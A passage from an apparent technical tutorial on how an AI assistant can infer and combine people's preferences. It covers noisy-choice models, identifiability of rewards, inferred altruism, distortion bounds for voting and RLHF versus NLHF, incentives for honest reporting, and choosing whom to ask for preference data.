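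This matters when the assistant compares people. Suppose Tomas has booked early slots over late ones 95% of the time and Wen 73% of the time, and only one early slot is left tonight. Their log odds are about 2.9 and 1. If the assistant assumes β = 1 for both, the slot is worth 2.9 to Tomas and 1 to Wen, so it gives the slot to Tomas. But Wen may book on her phone between meetings and often tap the wrong slot. If her β is 0.2, the early slot is worth 5 to her, and a utilitarian assistant should give it to her.

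An agent that assumes everyone chooses equally consistently therefore treats erratic choosers as people who care less. Anyone who is tired, hurried or new to the booking system would lose influence for reasons unrelated to their needs.

The assistant can still compare Wen's own gains. If she chooses an early slot over no slot 98% of the time, the log odds are 3.9. Having the early slot instead of none is then worth about four times as much to her as having it instead of a late one. This holds for any β, as long as it is the same for both choices. But without a common unit, dictatorship is still the only rule Sen's theorem allows. Nash welfare remains possible if the assistant measures everyone's gains from a fallback, such as having no access to the computer, because a mistake about Wen's β then changes only her unit.

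### What more observation cannot settle

In many applications, ambiguity does no harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learner does not need the true reward function if every function that fits the data leads to the same decision. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out when this holds for the Boltzmann model. It proves that, even if β is known and the model is exactly right, two reward functions produce the same behaviour whenever they differ only by a combination of two changes.

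One change, *potential shaping*, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ (phi) is any function that assigns a number to each situation and γ (gamma) is the discount applied to later rewards. This raises or lowers the value of every action available in a given situation by the same amount. For example, Wen can wait or cancel on evenings with a long queue, and adding 5 to the value of both would not change what she does. Her choices on those evenings therefore don't show how much worse a long queue is for her than a short one.

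The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose Wen submits a job every evening and it runs half the time. The evening might be worth 6 to her if the job runs and 2 if it doesn't, or it might be worth 4 either way because she values having submitted the job. Both average 4, so she submits the job in either case. But an assistant that decides whose jobs run needs to know whether running hers adds 4 points or nothing.

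Skalse and Abate show that neither change matters if the learned reward function is used only in the environment where the behaviour took place, because it still ranks that person's policies correctly there. This guarantee is lost if the probabilities of different outcomes change at all. Reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can then be as far apart as the paper's measure of distance allows. An assistant that takes over the scheduling changes these probabilities. However, the theorem describes the worst case among all mathematically possible reward functions, and a designer who assumes that Wen submits jobs to get their results would already exclude the strangest ones.

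If the goal is to rank one person's policies correctly, the Boltzmann model of behaviour tolerates a wrong value of β but no other kind of error. Even slightly wrong assumptions about how the person discounts the future, or about how the environment works, can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

A wrong β is harmless for one person because it only multiplies all their rewards by a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, likewise call rescaling unproblematic because it doesn't change the person's preference ordering. In a group, that constant becomes the person's weight in the sum. An error shared by everyone doesn't change the team's ranking of plans, but it does change how the team's welfare compares with the assistant's own score. Errors that differ from person to person are the serious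 ones because they can change that ranking.

### Unknown rationality

The Boltzmann model assumes that people tend towards what is good for them. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what can be learned without such an assumption. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

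Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Suppose Wen submits her job at six every evening. She may want the results and plan sensibly, want nothing and act from a fixed habit, or want to miss her deadline and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would achieve it. An agent that acts on one of these explanations cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

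When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that this doesn't help. Reversing both a person's goals and their planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the explanation that Wen is sensible and the explanation that she is self-defeating are almost equally simple. The explanation from habit is among the simplest because it is little more than a list of what she does. A realistic account is more complex because it must also describe her biases in detail. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they offer for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

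The weaker part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is the claim that realistic explanations are more complex than the degenerate ones, which is only a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so their results apply to languages they consider reasonable. But the sensible and self-defeating explanations remain hard to separate even if the conjecture is false.

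People nevertheless judge one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake) that observation alone cannot provide. An AI designer therefore has to choose which assumptions to build in.

### Adding assumptions and other data

Researchers have tried to make the behavioural model more realistic. Skalse and Abate describe versions for people who discount the future inconsistently and for people who avoid or seek risk. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a wrong behavioural model caused large errors in the inferred rewards and a better model reduced them. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model from data but met significant practical difficulties.

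The agent can also watch the same person in several environments. Rewards that explain what Wen does when the computer is busy may not explain what she does when it is idle, so the agent can rule them out. This reduces the ambiguity for people who choose well, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it may not help with people whose rationality is unknown, because a strange enough planner can explain their behaviour in every environment.

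None of these methods alone provides a common unit for different people's utilities. The designer can normalise everyone's utilities, with the drawbacks described earlier, or use what people say when asked to compare options. Behaviour can also supply the unit if the designer makes one interpersonal comparison. Suppose the designer judges that losing a finished result would be equally bad for Tomas and Wen. If Tomas makes a backup 95% of the time and Wen 73% of the time, and backups take them equally little effort, his β is about three times hers. The same percentages for early slots would then mean an early slot is worth the same to both.

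This calculation assumes that each person is equally consistent across tasks. If Wen is careless about backups but careful about bookings, the assistant would overestimate what the slot is worth to her. The method is still more transparent than assuming that everyone is equally consistent, because it uses a specific comparison that the team can discuss.

### When people already care about one another

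The assistant could estimate each person's utility perfectly and still miscalculate group welfare when it combines the estimates. Suppose Tomas often gives up slots for his colleagues Rosa and Wen because he wants their work to go well. The utility the assistant infers from his choices then reflects their interests as well as his own, so adding it to theirs counts part of their welfare twice.

To see the effect, call what each person wants for themselves their *intrinsic* utility. Suppose Tomas gives each colleague's intrinsic utility half as much weight as his own, while Rosa and Wen care only about themselves. The assistant is choosing between two schedules:

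| Schedule | Rosa | Tomas | Wen | Sum | Tomas's utility as inferred from choices | Sum using inferred utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

Schedule A has the higher sum of intrinsic utilities, but the assistant chooses B. Because Tomas is considerate, Rosa and Wen each count one and a half times as much as he does, so he loses influence. If he instead wants his colleagues to do badly, his hostility cancels part of their claims and he gains influence.

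If everyone is equally altruistic, the double counting doesn't change how the utilitarian sum ranks plans, because everybody's weight rises by the same factor. It can still change the rankings under other welfare functions. Suppose all three team members in the yearly plans example give each colleague half weight. In plan X, Wen's intrinsic utility is only 1, but her inferred utility is 1 + (10 + 7)/2 = 9.5 because her colleagues do so well. The lowest inferred utilities are 9.5 for X, 9.5 for Y and 8 for Z. Using inferred instead of intrinsic utilities moves Z from first to last under maximin, and changes the top plan under Nash welfare from Y to X.

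Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer means by welfare. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, Tomas is better off when Wen succeeds, and leaving that out would ignore something he wants. If the purpose is to divide computer time fairly, most people would probably not think Tomas should receive less because he is kind. Either way, the designer needs to know how much of his behaviour reflects concern for others.

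### Inferring altruism and intrinsic rewards together

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the two. In their model, the reward that guides agent i in a group of n is

Rᵢ = rᵢ + aᵢ · (average intrinsic reward of the other n − 1 agents)

where rᵢ is the agent's intrinsic reward and aᵢ is its altruism level. A selfish agent has a level of 0, and an antagonistic one has a negative level. In the example above, Tomas's level is 1, which gives each of his two colleagues half weight.

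Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, that each agent has the same altruism level towards everybody, and that an agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the situation and its own action. For their theorems, they also assume that the agents are in a *quantal response equilibrium*, a group version of the Boltzmann model in which each agent chooses noisily while taking account of how the others choose.

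Observing a single group is not enough to infer someone's utilities, because different combinations of altruism and intrinsic reward can produce the same behaviour. If Tomas lets Wen go first, he may care about her, or he may like late slots. Seeing him with other partners helps to distinguish these explanations. If he likes late slots, he would choose them whoever else is in the queue, but if he cares about others, his choices would depend on what his current partners need.

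Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can identify everyone's altruism level exactly, and everyone's intrinsic rewards up to an added constant, if each agent appears in two groups whose behaviour differs enough in a precise mathematical sense. In the best case, one extra agent and three groups are sufficient.

One study tested methods for estimating altruism on four simulated agents, who played randomly generated three-player games in all four possible groups of three. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the best method had an error of 0.024 with data from all four groups and 0.352 with data from only one. Two existing methods, which also used one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313. Another of the study's new methods had an error of 0.059 with one group, but it assumed the same equilibrium model that had generated the data.

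The second test was a simulated kitchen with three selfish or slightly antagonistic chefs, two of whom worked at a time. Villin and Dimitrakakis estimated what each chef wanted, then replaced one with an AI partner whose altruism they could adjust. When their method had data from all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards. With an existing method, raising the AI's intended altruism didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the AI's estimate of the chef's wishes still included the chef's hostility.

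The experiments used no human data, and the simulated agents followed the assumed reward formula. Real people often care more about some colleagues than others, which would violate the assumption of a single altruism level. The method also gives all agents the same consistency parameter, so it would still underestimate how much outcomes matter to someone who chooses erratically. Because it finds intrinsic rewards only up to an additive constant for each agent, the results suit the utilitarian sum better than maximin or Nash welfare, which need a common or meaningful zero.

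### Assuming that others want the same things

An agent that has seen little of others' behaviour can use *projection*, assuming that others value what it values. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman built this into a learning agent in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019). Their agent imagines trading places with another, uses its own learned values to judge how good that position would be, and weighs the result against its own prospects. Harsanyi's extended sympathy, by contrast, requires imagining the other person's tastes as well as their position.

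Projection avoids the consistency problem because the agent applies one scale to everybody. It works best for things that almost everyone in a group wants to avoid, such as physical damage or lost data. It fails where their goals differ. If Rosa's assistant judges every slot by its use for her ten-hour simulation, it will treat a twenty-minute slot as worthless, even though that may be all Wen needs before her deadline.

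Language models may use projection without being told to. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Gemini Pro play repeated games without knowing their opponents' utilities. In one game, each agent chose a quantity, each unit was worth a fixed amount to that agent, and the price per unit equalled the total quantity chosen. Yao and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that each agent estimated an opponent's payoff by copying its own payoff formula, including the value of a unit.

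The copied formula was correct when a unit was worth 15 to both agents. Both began with 5 units, the best selfish choice, and by the fifth round both had moved to 3.75, which maximises their combined payoff. Each agent's payoff per round rose from 25 to about 28.1. If a unit had been worth only 9 to the second agent, that agent's payoff at 3.75 units each would have been about 5.6, but the first agent would still have estimated it at 28.1.

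Yao and colleagues found that when the values differed widely, cooperation failed and the agents switched abruptly to selfish play. In the mathematical model they fitted to the games, an agent that notices its assumption is wrong gives less weight to others' payoffs. It becomes less cooperative instead of learning what the others want.

This is limited evidence about how common projection is. Yao and colleagues do not report how often the agents copied their own payoffs, and a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its actions. Their example of a cooperative prompt also told the agent that lower bids would benefit everyone and suggested bidding low as a signal, so projection may not have caused the cooperation.

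An agent can instead consider several possibilities about what others value. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2021) gives a learning agent a list of possible value functions for the others, each with a probability. The agent adds the probability-weighted average of these functions to its own reward, using "caring coefficients" to weight the two. Projection corresponds to putting all the probability on the agent's own values. In one example, an agent that no longer needs a tool has a reason to return it to the shed because others might need it.

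The method takes the probabilities as given. Observed behaviour can sometimes improve them. For example, if Wen always books twenty minutes, it becomes less likely that she needs ten hours. But behaviour cannot distinguish between possibilities that predict the same choices. Suppose the assistant considers it equally likely that the person who chose tea 73% of the time has a utility difference of 1 with β = 1 or a difference of 10 with β = 0.1. The expected difference is 5.5, and it will stay at 5.5 however many more choices the assistant observes.

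## What can an agent learn by asking?

An assistant that sees someone choose tea 73% of the time cannot tell whether the preference is mild or strong, but it can ask. Most systems ask people only to rank the options or pick the better of two. The usual reason, given by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, is that people find it easier to compare options than to put a number on each one.

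### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose 100 people vote on two options, a and b, and each person's utilities for the two add up to 1. Of these people, 51 very slightly prefer a, so each option is worth about 0.5 to them. For the other 49, b is worth 1 and a is worth 0. A majority vote selects a, which gives a total utility of about 25.5. Option b would have given about 74.5, or 2.9 times as much.

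The *distortion* of a method is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable group welfare to the welfare the method achieves with limited information, across every set of utilities that fits people's answers. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006. Majority voting between two options has a distortion of 3, and the ratio in the example approaches 3 as the two camps become equal in size.

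More options make the problem worse. Suppose 80 people rank ten schedules. Eight of the schedules are each the favourite of ten people. The other two, S and T, are nobody's favourite, but each is the second choice of 40 people. If a rule selects S, the following utilities would fit the rankings:

- Ten of the people who ranked S second are indifferent, so every schedule is worth 0.1 to them.
- The other 30 who ranked S second care only about their favourite.
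- The 40 who ranked T second value T and their favourite at 0.5 each.

S then has a total utility of 1 and T has 21. If the rule picks T or one of the eight favourites instead, a similar set of utilities makes that choice equally bad. So no rule that always picks a single schedule from these rankings can guarantee a ratio below 21.

*Plurality*, which selects the option with the most first places, has a distortion of at most m² when there are m options. With n people, the winner is the favourite of at least n/m of them. Each of these people values it at 1/m or more, because each person's m utilities add up to 1. The winner's total utility is therefore at least n/m², while no option can have a total above n. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no deterministic rule can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

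Choosing at random helps because no single set of utilities can make every choice bad. In the vote on ten schedules, a coin toss between S and T would give an average of 11 with the utilities above. One simple rule chooses among all the options with equal probability half of the time. The rest of the time, it favours options that people rank highly, giving one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third for each third place and so on. More complicated rules do slightly better, and *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) reports that the best possible distortion grows with √m. For 100 options, √m is 10 and m² is 10,000.

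These guarantees need some restriction on utilities, such as requiring each person's to add up to 1. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) explains that rankings otherwise reveal little about the utilitarian sum. If one of b's supporters valued b at 10,000, a majority vote for a would lose almost all achievable welfare. But the requirement is itself an interpersonal comparison, much like range normalisation, and the distortion bounds measure losses in this normalised sum.

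### When preferences behave like distances

Suppose the department is choosing where to put a printer, and each person's burden is the distance they have to walk. This decision has more structure, because distances have a common unit and obey the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than a detour. In this *metric* setting, distortion is the total distance for the selected option divided by the lowest possible total distance.

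The best guarantee for a rule that doesn't use chance is now 3, however many options there are. To see why it cannot be lower, suppose half of the people are at location b and the other half are midway between a and b, leaning very slightly towards a. The rankings are evenly split, so a rule may select a. If the locations are one unit apart, the average walk to a is 0.75 units, three times the average walk to b of 0.25 units. According to Anshelevich and colleagues, researchers conjectured in 2015 that some rule could achieve 3, and Gkatzelis and colleagues found one in 2020.

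The assumption is plausible for printers but less so for schedules. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that the assumption excludes some ordinary combinations of preferences. If Rosa likes both morning and night slots and Tomas likes mornings, the triangle inequality implies that Tomas cannot mind nights very much, when in fact he may hate them.

### A few questions about intensity

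*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens if the agent has everyone's ranking and can also ask each person a few questions about how much particular options are worth to them. In the vote between a and b, the agent only needs to ask each person how much their favourite is worth. People who prefer a say 0.5, and people who prefer b say 1. The revealed totals are 25.5 for a and 49 for b, so the agent selects b.

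In the vote on ten schedules, if the agent asks everyone how much they value their favourite, it picks a schedule with a total value of 11 instead of 1. In general, if the agent asks each person the value of their top k options and picks the option with the highest revealed total, the distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/k. With ten options (m = 10), this bound is 10 if the agent asks each person one question and 4 if it asks three.

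For long lists, Amanatidis and colleagues use each person's ranking to choose which options to ask about. The agent finds the point in the ranking where options become worth less than, say, half as much as the favourite. It can ask about the middle option, then the middle of the half that contains the point, and so on, which takes about ten questions for a list of 1,000 options. The agent then gives every option above that point the value of the lowest one among them, which may underestimate some options but never overestimates any. Repeating the search with other fractions makes the estimates more precise.

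| What the agent asks each person | Assumption | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, no element of chance | Utilities add up to 1 | Order of m² |
| Ranking, with an element of chance | Utilities add up to 1 | Order of √m |
| Ranking, no element of chance | Costs are distances | 3 |
| Ranking and the value of the favourite | Comparable values, none negative | At most m |
| Ranking and about log m values | Comparable values, none negative | Order of √m |
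| Ranking and about (log m)² values | Comparable values, none negative | A constant |

According to *Beyond the worst case* (2023), the number of questions needed to keep the distortion below a constant must grow with the number of options, m. For short lists, the agent can ask for every value. With ten options, (log₂ m)² is about 11, so the more elaborate method would save no questions.

Amanatidis and colleagues need one person's 0.5 to mean the same as another's, although they do not require each person's utilities to add up to 1. Their results still hold when people's scales differ slightly, because answers can be wrong by a limited factor. For example, if the agent knows all the answers and each is within a factor of 2 of the truth, it loses at most a factor of 4 in welfare. But scales that differ by a factor of 100 would still cause large losses.

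Instead of asking people for numbers, the agent can ask whether one option is at least twice as good as another. With about (log m)² such questions per person, the distortion is again at most a constant, provided that each person's utilities add up to 1. "Twice as good" makes sense only if utilities have a meaningful zero. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) uses an even easier format, in which people say whether a preference is strong or weak, and notes that many preference datasets already contain such answers.

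### The comparisons behind language models

Developers of language models collect people's comparisons on a very large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people see two responses and pick the better one. The developer fits a *reward model*, which gives each response a single score, to predict their picks. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. Both methods treat the picks as if they came from a single person.

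Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this can reduce average utility when people disagree. They assume each person follows the noisy-choice model described earlier, which is called the *Bradley-Terry model* when there are two options. They also assume that each person has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and that everyone has the same consistency β.

Noise makes the comparisons more informative, because if everyone always picked their favourite, the votes would carry no information about how much they cared. In the vote between a and b, the 51 nearly indifferent people would now pick each option about half the time. If β is 4.6, the 49 people who want only b would pick it 99% of the time. Option b would receive about 74 of the 100 votes, so a majority vote would select the better option.

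The votes still count weak preferences too heavily. At β = 4.6, raising a person's utility difference from 0 to 0.1 makes them 11 percentage points more likely to pick the better option, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds about half a point. Suppose 18.7% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, and the rest value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every pair of responses then splits the votes 50 to 50, so the votes don't distinguish the special response from the others, although its average utility is 0.187 and theirs is 0.081.

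Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind to prove that, with one comparison per person and a large number of possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.34 at β = 4.6 and 5 at β = 10. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about how strong their preferences are. Collecting more answers does not help if each comes from a different person. If each person answers several questions, the limit still applies to RLHF and many other methods, but a method that uses the connections between one person's answers might avoid it.

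*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, achieves this limit exactly. It looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half of the comparisons, on average, against any other mixture the developer allows, without giving each response a score. The name refers to Nash equilibrium in game theory, and the method does not maximise Nash welfare.

The guarantee follows in three steps:

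1. The NLHF mixture wins at least half of its comparisons against the mixture with the highest average utility.
2. Per point of utility difference, a weak preference moves the votes more than a strong one does, but at β = 4.6 by at most a factor of 2.34.
3. The best mixture can therefore have at most 2.34 times the average utility of the NLHF mixture. Otherwise it would win more than half of the comparisons.

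### Why RLHF can do worse

If nothing restricts how far the language model may move from its original behaviour, RLHF selects the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons, which voting theorists call the *Borda rule*. Gölz and colleagues proved that this rule's distortion is at most the square of NLHF's, or 5.5 at β = 4.6, and that when β is large it is at least about β, or twice NLHF's. Alipour and Goyal (2026) later showed in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that, when people rank all the options, the Borda rule's distortion is at most twice the limit, or 4.7 at β = 4.6.

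The gap widens when the language model has to stay close to its original behaviour, as it does in practice. A small version of the argument uses three responses, P, Q and R, with β = 4.6:

| Share of people | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Suppose R is clearly the best response but the original model hardly ever produces it, so the limit effectively leaves a choice between P and Q. If nearly all the comparisons in the data involve R, the scores of P and Q depend on how often each beats R. P beats R 4.6% of the time, and Q does so 4.9% of the time because the few people who favor Q like it so much. RLHF therefore selects Q, although P has five times Q's average utility. NLHF chooses P because P beats Q 70% of the time when the two are compared directly.

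In examples like this, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and it can be unlimited if the developer selects pairs for comparison in certain correlated ways. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model, while NLHF's guarantee holds in all these cases.

The exponential result relies on a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the original model tends to produce. A developer can make the two match by collecting comparisons of the model's own responses, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. Their results also describe worst cases, so they do not show how much welfare RLHF loses in existing systems.

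*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) questions whether NLHF's objective is the best one for training a language model. NLHF optimizes against the strongest possible opponent, which makes it more pessimistic than reward-based methods. This pessimism also produces the guarantee, so the choice depends on whether the developer cares more about typical or worst-case losses.

Average welfare can also be high when one group is badly served. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the NLHF guarantee to many overlapping groups at once. Their method gives users different mixtures of responses depending on their groups, and compares each group's welfare with what the best single mixture for that group would achieve. The number of preference comparisons it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse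 proportion to the size of the smallest group.

A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure welfare. In the worst-served group, the ratio of best possible to achieved welfare averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Both ratios are low, which suggests that typical losses can be much smaller than the theoretical limits, at least in this coffee data.

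### Why people may answer dishonestly

All these methods assume that people answer honestly, but people who know how the agent will use their answers may have reasons not to. If the agent adds up scores that have no upper limit, Wen could gain influence by multiplying hers. She could also exaggerate on a fixed scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the team's honest ratings of the three yearly plans, with Wen's last, are (10, 7, 1) for X, (7, 6, 3) for Y and (4, 4, 4) for Z, so X wins with 18 points. If Wen instead rates X and Y at 0 and Z at 10, the totals are 17, 13 and 18, and she gets Z, her favourite.

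Her colleagues can do the same. If everyone gives 10 to their favourite and 0 to the rest, X wins with 20 points. The ratings then show only each person's first choice, so adding them up amounts to a plurality vote, even though the assistant asked about intensity.

Under maximin, people can gain by appearing badly off. With honest ratings, the assistant selects Z because its lowest utility, 4, is the highest minimum of the three plans. If Rosa instead rates Y and Z at 0 and X at 10, the lowest ratings are 1 for X and 0 for Y and Z, so the assistant selects X and her utility rises from 4 to 10. Max-min sharing of a single resource can reward honest requests, but choosing between whole plans lets people gain by understating how well off the other plans would leave them.

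**Payments for the sum.** In 1973 Theodore Groves described a family of payments that make honesty the best policy when the agent maximises the sum. A common version charges each person for the loss they cause to others. Suppose the team has computing credits, each worth one point of utility to everyone:

1. Each person reports how much every plan is worth to them.
2. The assistant selects the plan with the highest total.
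3. For each person, it works out the highest total the others could have had if that person had not taken part.
4. The person pays the difference between that total and what the others get under the selected plan.

With honest reports, X wins. Without Rosa, the best plan for Tomas and Wen would have been Y, which gives them a total of 9 points instead of the 8 they get from X, so Rosa pays 1 credit. Tomas and Wen pay nothing because X would still have won if either one had been absent. If Wen exaggerated to get Z, her colleagues would have 8 points instead of 17, so she would pay 9 credits to gain 3 points.

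The payments work because they give each person the same goal as the assistant. Wen's utility minus her payment equals her own utility plus her colleagues' reported utilities, minus a number she cannot influence. She therefore wants the assistant to maximise the true total, and it does so if she reports honestly.

The team needs a currency that everyone values equally. If Rosa has a large grant and credits mean little to her, she can outbid Wen for a slot that Wen needs more. The assistant also cannot simply return Rosa's credit to the team, because refunds that depend on people's reports can reward lying again. Payments of this kind don't make honesty optimal under maximin either. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if there are at least three options, any of which can win, and people's values can take any form, payments can make honesty optimal only when the rule maximizes a weighted sum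 of those values, possibly with fixed bonuses for some options.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that, without payments or chance, dictatorship is the only rule that always makes honesty optimal when at least three options can win and people may have any preferences. Asking for utilities instead of rankings makes no difference. Without payments, a designer who rejects dictatorship has to restrict the preferences people may have, let chance play a part or accept some dishonesty.

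Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study two of these options. They treat an AI model's behaviour as a long series of choices between two actions, and assume that each person's welfare adds up over the series. People can then vote on each choice separately. Nobody can exaggerate how much they care, because a vote records only which action they prefer, and voting for the action they like less can only hurt them. But ignoring how strongly people prefer one action caused the loss in the vote between a and b, where the majority decision achieved only a third of the available welfare.

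*Random dictatorship* picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. People have no reason to lie, since their answers matter only if the rule picks them. In the vote between a and b, it selects b 49% of the time and achieves an average total of 49.5. The best total is 1.5 times as high, compared with 2.9 times for majority voting. With many options, random dictatorship can do much worse. If everyone has a different favourite that nobody else values, it never selects an option that everyone likes almost as much as their favourite. Alipour and Goyal find that its distortion grows in proportion to the number of options.

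### Choosing whom to ask

When collecting answers takes a lot of effort, an agent can ask only some people and predict the others' answers. Its model may then misrepresent people whose preferences are hard to predict. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose *welfare-aware preference acquisition* (WAPA), which uses a welfare function to decide whom to ask next.

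Ding and colleagues study how to train a language model on many people's choices between pairs of responses. A base model predicts every choice, and each question replaces one prediction with the person's real answer. Each person has an accuracy score, which is one minus the average squared error of the predictions and answers that represent them. Ding and colleagues call this score a utility, but it measures how well the data represent someone, not how well off they are.

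WAPA estimates the error of each of the base model's predictions by comparing it with the average prediction of several other language models. If the base model gives a 90% chance that Wen prefers the first response and the other models average 40%, the expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49. If all the models give a 50% chance that Tomas prefers the first response, the expected squared error is 0.25. An agent using WAPA would therefore ask Wen, while one using only the base model's uncertainty would ask Tomas.

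It then calculates how much the answer would raise the group's welfare. The gain is approximately

(expected error / number of questions) · (person's weight) · (accuracy score + ε)^(ρ − 1)

where ε is a small constant. The parameter ρ works like the exponent p of a power mean, so a lower ρ gives more priority to people with low scores. At ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, reducing the error of someone with a score of 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as an equal reduction for someone with 0.85. After each selection, WAPA updates that person's score and repeats the calculation. Ding and colleagues prove that this finds the best possible set of questions for the estimated welfare, as long as the predictions stay fixed.

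Their main tests use collections of fictional people with computer-generated preferences, and each method may ask about 20% of the comparisons. The following results are for the African collection, with everyone weighted equally and ρ = 1:

| How the method selects questions | Average score (%) | Score of worst-represented 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 |
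| Where the base model is least certain | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| Where the other models disagree with one another | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| WAPA | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| With advance knowledge of every answer | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Asking where the base model was least certain helped the worst-represented people no more than asking at random. WAPA helped them most among the methods without advance knowledge, and it had the same advantage in the other three main collections.

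Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting data. With WAPA, having answers to 20% of the comparisons gave 75–86% of the average improvement from having all the answers, compared with 50–59% for the next best method they report. The absolute differences were small, at 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. In an exploratory test, 13 human raters judged how well responses suited the fictional people. On average, they ranked the WAPA model about as highly as one trained on every answer, although they put the latter first more often.

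The choice of welfare function affected who received questions more than it affected the trained model. Doubling the weights of a selected 10% of people, with ρ = 1, gave them over a third of the questions and raised their average score by 9 to 10 points, but lowered everyone else's somewhat. With ρ = −5, their gain fell to about 4 points, and everyone else's scores fell much less. After training, however, four settings of the weights and ρ changed each measure by at most 0.13 points for people in the training data. WAPA's lead over random selection was at least 0.37 points, so most of its benefit seems to come from finding wrong predictions.

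WAPA can miss people whom all the models misjudge in the same way. If every model gives a 90% chance that Wen prefers the first response, the expected error for her is only 0.09, even if she prefers the second. WAPA then gives little priority to asking her. The experiments cannot show how often this would happen with real people, because the main collections are synthetic. Ding and colleagues also tested question selection, but not training, on opinion-survey data from four regions.

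### When is another question worth its cost?

Ding and colleagues fix the number of questions in advance, so their method does not determine when to stop asking. The general rule in decision theory is that a question is worth asking if the expected welfare of the agent's choice after hearing the answer exceeds that of its best choice now by more than the welfare lost by asking.

Suppose the last early slot tonight is worth 2.9 to Tomas. Based on Wen's past bookings, the assistant thinks the slot is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5 to her. Her expected utility is 3, so the assistant gives her the slot if it doesn't ask. If it does ask, Wen gets the slot if she says 5, and Tomas gets it if she says 1. Asking therefore raises expected welfare from 3 to (5 + 2.9)/2 = 3.95, so the assistant should ask if interrupting Wen reduces welfare by less than 0.95.

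Uncertainty alone does not make a question valuable. If the slot were worth either 3 or 5 to Wen, she should get it in both cases, so her answer would change nothing. A question is also worth less when the answer is unreliable. If Wen's answer is right only 80% of the time, the question's value falls from 0.95 points to 0.55. But one answer may improve many decisions. If the same conflict arises on 20 evenings and Wen's needs stay the same, a single reliable answer is worth 19 points.

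The calculation also has to allow for dishonesty. If Wen knows that saying 5 will get her the slot, she has a reason to say it even when the slot is worth only 1 to her. The assistant would then learn nothing from her answer, so asking would have no value. Charging her 2.9 credits for the slot, the amount Tomas loses, would make the question useful again, because she would then want the slot only if it were worth 5 to her.

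## How can an agent estimate demand for a shared resource?

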